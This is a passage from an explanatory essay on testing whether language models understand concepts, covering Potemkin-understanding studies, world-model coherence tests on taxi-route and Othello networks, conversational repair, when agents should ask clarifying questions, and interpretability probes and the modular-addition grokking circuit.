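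Vafa and colleagues devised a stricter test for a model they had trained on street directions in Manhattan. The model's routes were accurate 99% of the time, but when the researchers tried to combine them into a single map, it contained invented roads, leaps across Central Park and diagonals through the grid. The test revealed problems that no single route would have shown, because it compared many answers that had to be true together.

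### Keystone questions

An examiner can also vary how someone has to use a concept, for example by asking for a definition and then for an example. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks, Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan, builds its tests on this. It starts from the puzzle of why teachers trust a few questions about haikus when no exam could include every poem that might or might not be one.

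Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, when they should have 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a well-chosen question will reveal the mistake. The researchers call a set of such questions a keystone.

To state this exactly, let X be all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of "haiku" and poems that might be haikus. An interpretation f labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. Let Fₕ be the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone S is a minimal set of strings for which

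if f is in Fₕ, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Suppose people could interpret "haiku" in only three ways: as a poem of 5-7-5 syllables, as a poem of 5-8-5 syllables, or as any poem of three lines. Then the single question of whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku would be a keystone, because only a person with the correct interpretation would answer no.

A machine might have a fourth interpretation, in which a haiku has 5-7-5 syllables unless it mentions a dishwasher. It would answer the keystone question correctly but misjudge some poems. This rule resembles those proposed by Kripke's sceptic, and exams for people don't test for it because nobody makes that mistake. The paper defines potemkin understanding as answering every keystone question correctly while having the wrong interpretation. Each string the model then gets wrong is a "potemkin", named after the sham villages supposedly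 built to impress Catherine the Great.

A keystone is a set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they understand the concept being tested. Keystones are also a valid test for language models if every interpretation of the concept that a model can have is one that a human could also have. Otherwise, a model could pass a law exam without the understanding that the same marks would indicate in a student.

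### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones, assuming that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, including slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right.

The researchers then gave the models three kinds of tasks for the concepts they had defined correctly: deciding whether something was an example of the concept, producing an example that met certain constraints, and editing a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. They took some of the poems from recent competitions so that no model could have seen them in training. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum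 where people ask whether they are overreacting.

| Task | Potemkin rate in the paper | Share of answers that were wrong | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 28% | 24% to 33% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% | 23% to 62% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% | 29% to 52% |

A model that guesses yes or no in classification is wrong half the time, so the paper doubles the classification error rate to make 1 correspond to guessing. It does not double the error rates in the other two columns.

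"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" describes a case in which GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it said that it did not. The paper claims that no human would give this combination of answers.

The case also suggests that some models don't have one consistent wrong interpretation. To test this, the researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate query whether the result was an example. On a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing, incoherence averaged 0.22, which means models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 0.03. In an earlier related result, GPT-4 and other models frequently could not answer questions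 about text and images that AI had generated, according to Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*.

A last procedure needs no human examiner. When a model answered a question from a standard benchmark correctly, the researchers had it write five related questions, answer them, and grade the answers. One model correctly worked out that two people were third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. Whenever a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, so rejections give a lower bound on its errors. The bound averaged 31%, or 0.62 on the doubled scale.

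### Objections to the Potemkin result

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to use them. If so, a definition is not a keystone even for people, and a model that defines a concept but can't apply it may be failing as people do. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by simulating stricter keystones, which required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. Performance on further examples improved only modestly. But they didn't show that any of these stricter tests was a keystone for people, which would require studying the mistakes people make.

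The same post criticises the paper for having no human baseline. In response to the concern that its tasks were too hard, the paper gives examples of mistakes that people who understood the concepts would not make. This response is weak because the paper's main claim is a comparison with people.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that many failures taken as proof that models don't reason have close human parallels. It cites findings like those from a task by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and participants must choose which to turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, but most people miss the 7. When the rule is instead that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, far more people correctly check the underage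 drinker.

The post is less reliable about the numbers. The objection that doubling makes them look worse is fair for classification, but the post halves every rate, even though the paper never doubled the ones for producing and editing examples. The error rate on those tasks was 40%, not the 20% given in the post.

Incoherent models also pose a problem for the formal definition, which assumes that a model has a single interpretation f. If a model calls a pair of words a slant rhyme when writing but denies it when grading, no single f describes it. Its failure may be real, but it differs from that of the imaginary machine with the rule about dishwashers, which would be consistent.

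These objections do not overturn the useful finding that, for those seven models, a correct definition was a poor guide to whether the model could use the concept. The paper lacks the human data needed to support its further claim that the models failed in ways people do not.

The physics study recorded which wrong options students and models chose on multiple-choice questions. On one item about motion without friction, GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong option in 93% of its runs, while only 21% of students got the item wrong. On another, students' mistakes were spread over several wrong options, while each model mostly chose one. These results don't necessarily show that models make different mistakes from people, because 30 runs of one model are more like one student answering 30 times than like 30 students, and a single confused student would probably stick to one wrong option as well.

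### What later models score

The 2025 study tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which their makers have since replaced several times, so its rates do not describe current systems. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) is the closest to an update, but it tested something different: whether ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with their own earlier output. It used 12 kinds of test on 491 concepts. In one, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then had to answer the rewritten question.

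Mancoridis and Hitzig corrected the scores for chance, so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's agreement with itself averaged 0.89 when it had produced a valid example of a concept and 0.67 when the example was invalid. Part of the gap may come from a tendency to say yes, and they say they did not fully separate this from inconsistency. In one case of inconsistency, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered the six-yard line in a football stadium as an example of something clearly marked, often seen and strategically important, then denied that it had all the listed attributes.

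If chance is one half in both tests, subtracting these scores from 1 puts them on the same scale as the earlier incoherence scores. That gives 0.11 for valid examples and 0.33 for invalid ones, for an average of 0.22, the same as the 2025 figure. The match is probably a coincidence, since both the models and the concepts had changed, but the newer models clearly still contradicted themselves.

Agreeing with oneself is only part of understanding. The student who believes in 5-8-5 haikus would write one, recognise it as a haiku and score perfectly for consistency. Mancoridis and Hitzig found something similar in medicine when they compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after the researchers adjusted for performance on ordinary medical questions. Within a single model, however,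 greater consistency about a concept did not predict more mistakes about it. The result is a reason not to use consistency as a substitute for correctness, but with only ten models, it is weak evidence that consistency does any harm.

Other failures have disappeared. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed completely under surprisingly simple conditions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that a training quirk in now obsolete models had caused this and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. Anyone who cites a failure as evidence about "language models" should therefore name the models and say when they were tested.

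### When a wrong answer does not show a lack of understanding

Linguists have long distinguished competence, the knowledge or ability that someone has, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows English grammar. Wrong answers, which have so far counted against understanding, may likewise reflect a failure of performance rather than a lack of competence.

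*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) describes an experiment in which weaker models seemed much better at answering questions about knowledge than at using it. The models had to act on what they and their teammates knew about the contents of containers, and the weaker ones failed. When asked directly, these same models were right 74% of the time about what they themselves knew and 86% of the time about what a teammate knew. The 74% is not impressive, since guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right. When asked about a teammate who had not seen the contents change, they correctly gave the teammate's outdated belief 79% of the time.

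Van Duijn and colleagues list three possible explanations for such a gap. The model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unprompted, or represent the relevant facts without using them to choose an action. They suggest that a model may reason about beliefs only when a situation looks like a test of that reasoning. Some models also make the opposite error, attributing a false belief to someone whose belief is true.

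An examiner can choose between these explanations by removing the suspected obstacle. If reminding the model that its teammate has not looked in the container corrects its next move, the model probably had the ability and was not using it. If reminders, simpler rules and a written record of who saw what all make no difference, that explanation becomes less plausible. Without such a check, someone defending the model could dismiss any failure as a lapse of performance.

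The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that people often misjudge language models by treating human performance as the standard, an error they call anthropocentric bias. In one form, examiners overlook obstacles that hinder a model but would not affect a person. In another, they dismiss a model's successful strategy because people would not use it.

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so it has less computation available if it must answer immediately than if it writes something first. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at New York University let models write strings of meaningless dots before answering, and that the dots could work as well as readable reasoning. The models needed special training to benefit, and the tasks were artificial. Still, an examiner who demands an immediate answer may be taking away something the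 model needs, and experience with human students would not suggest letting it write dots first.

Comparisons with people can also be unfair when the people are better prepared for the test. Earlier experiments had found that language models did badly, and worse than people, on sentences with several clauses nested inside each other. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, pointed out in 2022 that the people had received instructions and practice and the models had received neither. After he added a few worked examples to the prompt, the largest model he tested did better than the people had, including on sentences more deeply nested than those the people were given. The original failure was partly a misunderstanding of the task rather than of the grammar.

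The other form of the bias matters less for purely ability-based accounts of understanding, which do not ask how a system succeeds. It matters a great deal for model-based accounts, because someone has to decide whether an unfamiliar internal strategy counts as understanding. There is good reason to reject a strategy that works only on the test, whether a person or a machine uses it, but it would be a mistake to reject one merely because no human uses it.

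The distinction between competence and performance also matters for interpreting the Potemkin results. GPT-4o produced a word that did not rhyme and then recognised that it did not. It evidently had some ability to recognise rhymes, and it may have failed to produce one because it writes one token at a time and cannot go back to revise. Recognising the error afterwards does not help someone who wants a poem, but it is evidence that GPT-4o had more of the concept of rhyme than its poem suggested.

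### How a reply reveals a misreading

Ordinary conversation tests understanding, because a reply shows how the listener took what was said. If a Sheffield United supporter asks a chatbot how United got on and it replies with Manchester United's score, the supporter can see the mistake and answer "No, I meant Sheffield". The sociologist Emanuel Schegloff called this kind of correction third-position repair, because it follows the question, in first position, and the reply that reveals the misreading, in second. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) quotes his description of it as conversation's "last structurally provided defense of intersubjectivity", meaning the last regular opportunity for two speakers to make sure they understand each other.

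This test works only if the reply shows how the agent understood the request. If a supporter asks about one club, the chatbot looks up another, and both won 2–0, the supporter can't detect the mistake from the reply "They won 2–0". An agent that deletes files without warning reveals a misunderstanding only after the damage is done, but if it first writes "I'll delete everything more than a year old", the user can stop it.

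Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan called the broader process grounding. People in a conversation keep adding to their common ground, the information they take themselves to share, and they look for enough evidence of understanding for their present purposes. A nod may be enough in a conversation about the weather, but a pilot repeats an air traffic controller's instruction word for word. Discussing Clark and Brennan's work, Abbaschian notes that each medium takes away some of the resources for grounding. Someone typing to a chatbot can reread the exchange but cannot see a puzzled face.

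In conversations between people, someone starts a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, according to research that Abbaschian cites. People do so less often when they know they are talking to an artificial agent. The lack of a repair is therefore weaker evidence that an agent has understood than that a person has.

A reply can also hide a misreading by sounding like agreement. Bensen had told a model that a software framework would be rebuilt and unified some day, but that today's job was to escape a frustrating loop. The model replied "Got it" and offered a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'". Bensen believes the model turned a promise for the future into a ban. When models from ten families were shown the exchange, none identified the reversal without help. However, Bensen was the only judge, and the phrase may have meant only that today's plan would not discuss unifying later. The models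 may have missed a misunderstanding or read the reply more charitably than Bensen did.

### How often models notice a problem themselves

Understanding should help a system notice that something has gone wrong before anyone tells it. *RPCBench* (2026) measures how often models point out a false premise in a request for a recommendation when nobody has asked them to check. GPT-5.5 did so in 59.6% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 58.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 60.0%. When they noticed a problem, they usually located it correctly, scoring roughly 0.9 out of 1. The benchmark does not measure how often models ask what an ambiguous instruction means.

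The coding sessions analysed by Tang and colleagues provide the best figures on repairs in real work. Only 1,504 of the 16,118 breakdowns (9.33%) had a resolution recorded in the log. The other problems may also have been solved, since developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success.

| How the breakdown was resolved | Share of visible resolutions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
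| The agent fixed it after the developer objected | 91.49% | 1,376 |
| The developer took over | 5.52% | 83 |
| The agent corrected itself | 2.99% | 45 |

The study counted only breakdowns that a developer objected to, so it usually missed cases where an agent misread a request, realised this two steps later and quietly changed course. Its results therefore don't show that agents almost never catch their own mistakes.

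The table is better evidence about what happens to misreadings that reach the user, which seldom get resolved unless the user says something. Agents corrected themselves more often after malformed commands, in about a fifth of visible resolutions, because the computer returns an error message. A failed test can likewise show an agent that its code does not work. But when an agent builds a working page of the wrong kind, no error message appears, and often only the developer can point out the mistake.

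A model may not recover from a misunderstanding even after it is corrected. Bensen cites experiments from 2025 by Philippe Laban and colleagues, who gave models underspecified tasks over several turns. Once a model had committed to a wrong assumption, it typically failed to abandon it. Those models are now old, but the experiments suggest that any test of repair should also check whether the agent's later actions follow the corrected reading, since an agent can easily write "You're right, I meant to keep that file" without acting on it.

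### When an agent should ask

An agent can avoid some repairs by asking before it acts. Whether it should depends on how likely its reading is, how much a mistake would cost and how much a question would cost. Suppose that the agent told to delete the old backups thinks it 90% likely that "old" means superseded. Deleting the wrong file would cost the user 50 units, and answering a question would cost 1. If acting on the right reading costs nothing and a question settles the matter, the expected losses are

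acting: 0.1 × 50 = 5
asking: 1

The agent should ask, even though its reading is probably right. More generally, if p is the probability that its reading is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong one and c the cost of asking, it should ask whenever

(1 − p) × L > c.

With these values, the agent should ask unless it is at least 98% sure. If the files were easy to restore and L, the loss from a mistake, were only 5, the expected loss from acting would be 0.5, and asking would waste the user's time. The agent can sometimes lower L, for example by moving the file to a recycle bin.

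The calculation is only as accurate as the agent's estimate of p. An agent that is 99% sure when it should be 90% sure will put the expected loss of acting at 0.5 and go ahead, although the real expected loss is 5. The agent also has to think of the other reading. If it never considers that "old" might mean more than a year old, it has no reason to ask.

A good clarifying question can be evidence of understanding. If an agent told to delete the old files in a folder asks, "Do you mean the copies we've replaced, or everything more than a year old?", it has identified two readings that matter for that folder. An agent that saw only the words of the instruction would have trouble producing this question. "Could you please clarify?" is much weaker evidence, since even the railway telephone system DIALOGOS could ask callers to repeat themselves. Asking for confirmation before every deletion is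 also weak evidence, because a program could do so without understanding any instruction.

A better test is based on when an agent asks for clarification. The examiner could give it the same ambiguous instruction in two folders, one where both readings pick out the same file and one where they pick out different files. An agent that asks only in the second folder, and then acts on the answer, has responded to whether the ambiguity matters to the user. If it asks in both, it may just have a habit of asking.

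An agent's failure to ask about an ambiguous request is harder to interpret. The agent may have missed the ambiguity, or it may have noticed it and judged that a mistake would do little harm. It may also have learned in training that people give lower ratings to answers that end in questions. An examiner can distinguish between some of these explanations by raising the stakes. If the agent still doesn't ask when the affected folder holds the only copy of a project, it is less likely to have judged the harm to be small, but it may still have seen both readings and taken the risk.

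## Internal structure as a criterion of understanding

An agent that deletes the right backup without asking may have weighed two readings of "old" or considered only one. Its behaviour so far fits both possibilities, but what it does next time might depend on which is true. Similarly, LOOK-UP and EQUATION could give the same answer for every value in the table but different answers at 1.5 seconds. On a model-based account, a system's understanding would lie in its internal structure. Someone who prefers an ability-based account still has a practical reason to examine that structure, namely to predict what the system will do in untested cases.

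*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a variant of Connect 4. Two players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of possible positions, because so few positions contain a full column. A program that counts the discs in each column does hardly any better on a test of legal moves. Once a column fills, however, the counting program avoids it, while the random one keeps choosing it about one time in seven. An examiner who could see that one program keeps a count could tell the two apart before any column filled.

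### Probes and interventions

At each layer, a neural network's state is a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers are unlabelled, so researchers have to work out what information they carry and whether the network uses it.

They usually start with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent has taken "old" to mean superseded or more than a year old. The procedure would be:

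1. Collect many instructions whose context makes one of the two readings clear, and label each one.
2. Run the network on them and record its activations at a chosen layer.
3. Train the probe to predict the label from the activations alone.
4. Test the probe on instructions that it has not seen.

The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant:

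score = w · x + b.

With only two activations, x = (3, 1), and w = (2, −1) and b = −2, the score is 6 − 1 − 2 = 3. For x = (1, 2), the score is −2. A positive score might stand for "superseded" and a negative score for "more than a year old". Real networks have hundreds or thousands of activations per layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

A probe can score well for the wrong reason. If every "superseded" example is about a database, the probe may have learned to detect databases. Millière and Buckner describe a real case in which probes trained to separate true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes had evidently learned something that only correlated with truth in the training examples.

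A probe may accurately detect information that the network doesn't use. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained networks on transcripts of the board game Othello and probed them for the contents of each square. For comparison, they also probed a network with random weights. Its moves were illegal 93% of the time, yet a probe correctly identified the contents of about 74% of the squares, compared with about 53% for always answering "empty". The probe could do this because the network's input contained the list of moves, and its random computations preserved some of that information.

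To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers intervene. They change the activations, leave the input alone, and see whether the behaviour changes in the way their hypothesis predicts. An ablation removes something. Steering adds some amount α of the direction d that the probe associates with a feature:

x′ = x + αd.

If the researcher pushes the agent's activations towards "more than a year old" and the agent switches from Monday's copy to the closed project, the reading was probably guiding its choice. In a real ablation experiment, which Millière and Buckner also cite, researchers erased a language model's information about whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, and the model became worse at choosing a matching verb.

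### Three tiers of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue that findings like these justify crediting language models with certain kinds of understanding. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three tiers by what is connected.

| Tier | Condition | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
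| Conceptual understanding | One internal feature unites the many descriptions and appearances of a thing, and affects what the model does | A Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Understanding of the state of the world | The model connects features into facts and, in the more demanding form, updates them as the situation changes | The board inside a network trained on Othello |
| Principled understanding | A compact circuit computes the answers to a whole class of cases, so the model no longer depends on memorised ones | A network that adds numbers by rotating them round a circle |

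Researchers at Anthropic found the Golden Gate Bridge feature in 2024 with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, which is evidence against it representing bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

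That reply is evidence that the feature can control what Claude writes, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary conversation, where it never gets near that value. Researchers also still disagree about whether sparse autoencoders find features that the model uses, since the method can split one feature into several or merge several into one.

For facts that stay the same, Beckmann and Queloz point to connections in a model's weights. For example, an active bridge feature can raise the activity of a feature for being in San Francisco, which supplies the fact when it is needed. Othello is a harder case because the facts change with every move. One model may reach the top tier for one task and rely on memorised text for the next, so Beckmann and Queloz ask which mechanism produces a given answer instead of using the tiers to rank whole models.

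### From memorised sums to angles

The best example of the top tier is a very small network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on modular addition in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. In modular addition, numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. Their clock had 113 positions, so 55 + 71 gave 126 − 113 = 13. They trained the network on the answers to 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

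The model soon answered all the sums it was trained on correctly and almost none of the others, as a lookup table would. The researchers kept training it on the same sums, and after roughly 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the unseen sums climbed to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking.

By then, the network was turning each number into an angle. It works with a few frequencies, each of which fixes how far round the circle one step goes. For a clock with P positions and frequency k, the step is ω = 2πk/P, and the procedure is as follows:

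1. Represent a by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), which together give a point on a circle, and do the same for b.
2. Combine them into the point for a + b, using the school identity cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb) and the matching one for the sine.
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is highest when c equals a + b on the clock.
4. Add up the scores from the different frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

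On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. At frequency 1, each step is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The cosine of the sum of these angles is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is 0.87. These are the coordinates of the point at 60°, which represents 2. The network doesn't have to subtract 12, because the angles wrap around after a full circle.

A single frequency leaves the right answer only slightly ahead of its neighbours. Adding a second, at which each step is 150°, separates them:

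| Candidate answer | Score at 30° a step | Score at 150° a step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

With 113 positions, the neighbours are much closer. At frequency 1 they would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The trained network instead used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its immediate neighbours about −2.

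Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that the network worked this way. Scores of the form cos(ω(a + b − c)) accounted for 95% of the variation in its output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its answers much worse. Keeping only those five in the output reduced its error by 70%, because remnants of memorisation had been interfering with its answers.

They also tracked the change during training. At intervals they deleted the five frequencies from the output and tested the network on the sums it had been trained on. For the first 1,400 passes the deletion made little difference, because the network was relying on memory. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes the deletion did more and more damage, although performance on unseen sums hardly changed. Then weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply. An examiner who tested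 the network on new sums after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it could only memorise, although inspecting its internal structure would have shown that the general method was almost complete.

The network can only add two numbers on one size of clock. Beckmann and Queloz call its understanding crystallised, because training fixed it and the network cannot adapt to a new kind of problem. They contrast this with fluid understanding, the ability to work out a new principle when a problem first comes up.

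Later work has found related methods elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating network that receives numbers as images and also learns to add them using periodic features and trigonometric identities. Multiplication looked like an exception, because the networks that learned it seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to the use of the wrong mathematical tool. Multiplying numbers amounts to adding their logarithms, and a version of this holds for clock arithmetic. On a clock with seven positions, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. An analysis using these logarithms shows that the network uses a few frequencies and reduces multiplication to addition.

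Failing to find structure in a network is therefore weak evidence that it has none. Networks trained on the same task can also have different structures. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which networks trained with different settings learned qualitatively different ways of doing modular addition.

### A board that researchers could edit

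In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change to the player's colour. A list of moves therefore records where the discs are but not their current colours, since a disc can change colour several times.

Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves. It was given only the names of the squares, not the board or the rules, and had to predict the next move. Its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorising games could not explain this, because another network did almost as well (0.02%) when trained without the quarter of games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings.

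Linear probes for black, white and empty squares had error rates above 20%. More complex probes reduced the error to 1.7%, so the network did represent the board, but apparently in a nonlinear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy reached 99.6%. The network represented discs by their owner relative to the current player rather than by colour.

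They then shifted the network's activations in 1,000 unfinished games so that one disc changed owner in its representation of the board, and compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The network made 0.10 errors on average, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues had already obtained similar results with their own method, including on boards that no legal game could produce. The network could hardly have memorized the right moves for those boards.

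### A street map with impossible streets

A good result from a probe can mislead, as Vafa and colleagues' taxi network shows. Its routes were accurate but implied roads that Manhattan does not have. The researchers turned taxi journeys between 4,580 intersections into lists of directions such as "north, east, east" and trained networks to predict the next turn. One network learned from the shortest routes between pairs of places, and another from 91 million random walks through the streets.

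Nearly every turn that the networks predicted was legal, and a probe could usually read off the current intersection. The researchers then tested whether the predictions were consistent with each other. Two routes to the same corner, with the same destination still ahead, should allow the same continuations, while routes to different places should allow different ones. Finally, they forced the networks to take detours.

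| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe reads the right intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Treats two routes to the same place alike (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Finds the continuations that separate two places (1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours | 8% | 100% |
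| Valid routes when 75% of turns are random detours | 0% | 74% |

The map with flyovers and impossible streets came from the better of these networks, the one trained on random walks. To check whether the network could have had an accurate map and just made occasional mistakes, the researchers added mistakes to real routes at the same rate and drew a map from those. That map looked much more like Manhattan.

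Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests they had used on the taxi networks on two of the Othello networks from Li's study. The network trained on random games did well and played almost perfectly after forced detours. The network trained on about 112,000 championship games failed to recognise most pairs of openings that led to the same board, and its play broke down as soon as a detour was introduced. The two had looked similar on probes and tests of legal moves. In both domains, networks trained on random sequences had the more coherent structure, perhaps because expert players and taxi drivers visit so few of the possible positions.

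These coherence tests are behavioural, as they use only the continuations that a network accepts, yet they exposed a fault that the probe had missed. Examining a network's internal structure is therefore no substitute for well-designed tests, and the two work best together.

Evidence from larger models is mixed so far. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board. This makes it seem less likely that the original result was peculiar to one small network, though the models were still learning Othello and not the open-ended world that their usual text describes. When Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats, GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for treating equivalent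 sets of clues alike. Newer models may be more consistent.

### Many shortcuts to one sum

Researchers at Anthropic have since traced how particular answers are produced in much larger models. Beckmann and Queloz report that when Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum at about 92, another computed that it ended in 5, and a third computed that its last two digits were 95. These pathways combined to produce the answer. Factual recall can work in the same way. In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" raised the scores of sports in general, while the name raised the score of basketball in particular.

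Does a system that adds like this understand addition? From a rough estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, it correctly gets 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. But if the estimate slipped to 89, it would get 85, which is wrong by ten. Someone who understood carrying would be unlikely to make that mistake without noticing.

However, a better test is how far the combination of mechanisms can be trusted, not how many there are. The modular-addition network also combines five calculations that would be unreliable separately, and people who add in their heads often check the last digit. Anyone who follows the trigonometry can see that the network's five scores together single out the right answer for every pair of numbers on the clock. A collection of shortcuts has no such guarantee and may fail wherever its parts disagree.

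Cruder mechanisms can also override useful structure. In a 2025 study that Beckmann and Queloz discuss, researchers found a circuit that handled the logical form of simple arguments correctly, but other parts of the model responded to whether the content was plausible. The model was more likely to accept a valid argument about apples and fruit than an equally valid one concluding that some apples are institutions. People show a similar bias, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people are better at overriding it, and that a model with so many shallow mechanisms alongside its sound ones does not deserve the trust we give someone who understands.

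The Othello network seems to have shortcuts too. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. A simpler rule may be enough when few squares are empty. But editing a disc late in the game still changed the network's moves as expected, so it had not stopped using the board.

### Structure that does nothing

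A network can also contain structure that it barely uses. Six frequencies stood out in the first layer of the modular-addition network, but only five played a significant part later in the computation. A researcher who examined only that layer would have wrongly concluded that the network's method relied on all six.

The layout of the Othello board is a more uncertain case. When Beckmann and Queloz plotted the directions the probes had found for the 64 squares in two dimensions, neighbouring squares appeared next to each other, roughly in a grid. They did not test whether the network used this arrangement. Li and colleagues had seen a fainter, more jumbled version even when they probed random transformations of the moves, so some of the grid may come from the method of probing.

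A model-based account of understanding has to require that a system use its internal structure. Otherwise, a network that encoded the board perfectly but chose its moves at random would count as understanding Othello, which hardly anyone would accept. Chen and colleagues note that such accounts need another adjustment. Many philosophers treat understanding as a kind of knowledge, and knowledge is usually thought to require belief, which machines may not have. The account can avoid that dispute by requiring only representations with the right content.

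### Using a map and making one

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) argues that a network that has an accurate map and uses it may still be unable to make a map of somewhere new. Wu imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. Both can find routes that the mapmaker never thought of. They then receive reports about a different set of paths between six places, covering all fifteen possible connections. One system builds a new map from the reports, and the other keeps using the old one.

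Questions about the original map could not have revealed this difference, because the two systems would have answered them all identically. Wu also distinguishes between learning from a description and learning from examples. A system may apply a new rule perfectly when someone states it, yet be unable to work out the same rule from labelled cases, even when no other rule fits them.

The distinction matters when a user instructs an agent. The user can explain, "By 'old' I mean replaced by a newer copy", or can correct the agent each time it picks the wrong file. An agent that follows the explanation may never learn from the corrections, so the first ability is not proof of the second.

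Wu's objection to the Othello and modular-addition results is modest. Wu accepts that the Othello network uses a representation of the board and that the arithmetic network can handle sums absent from its training data. Wu disputes only the further claim that the finished networks could learn another game or operation from examples. A network that cannot do this may still understand a good deal about its own task, just as people who can read a map of the London Underground but could not survey a tunnel understand a good deal about getting from one station to another.

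Wu also gives a reason to value internal evidence. If a system has an accurate map and a search procedure that provably finds the shortest route, an examiner can trust its answers even to questions it hasn't been tested on. A long run of correct answers gives much less assurance, as the taxi networks showed.

### What an internal misreading would look like

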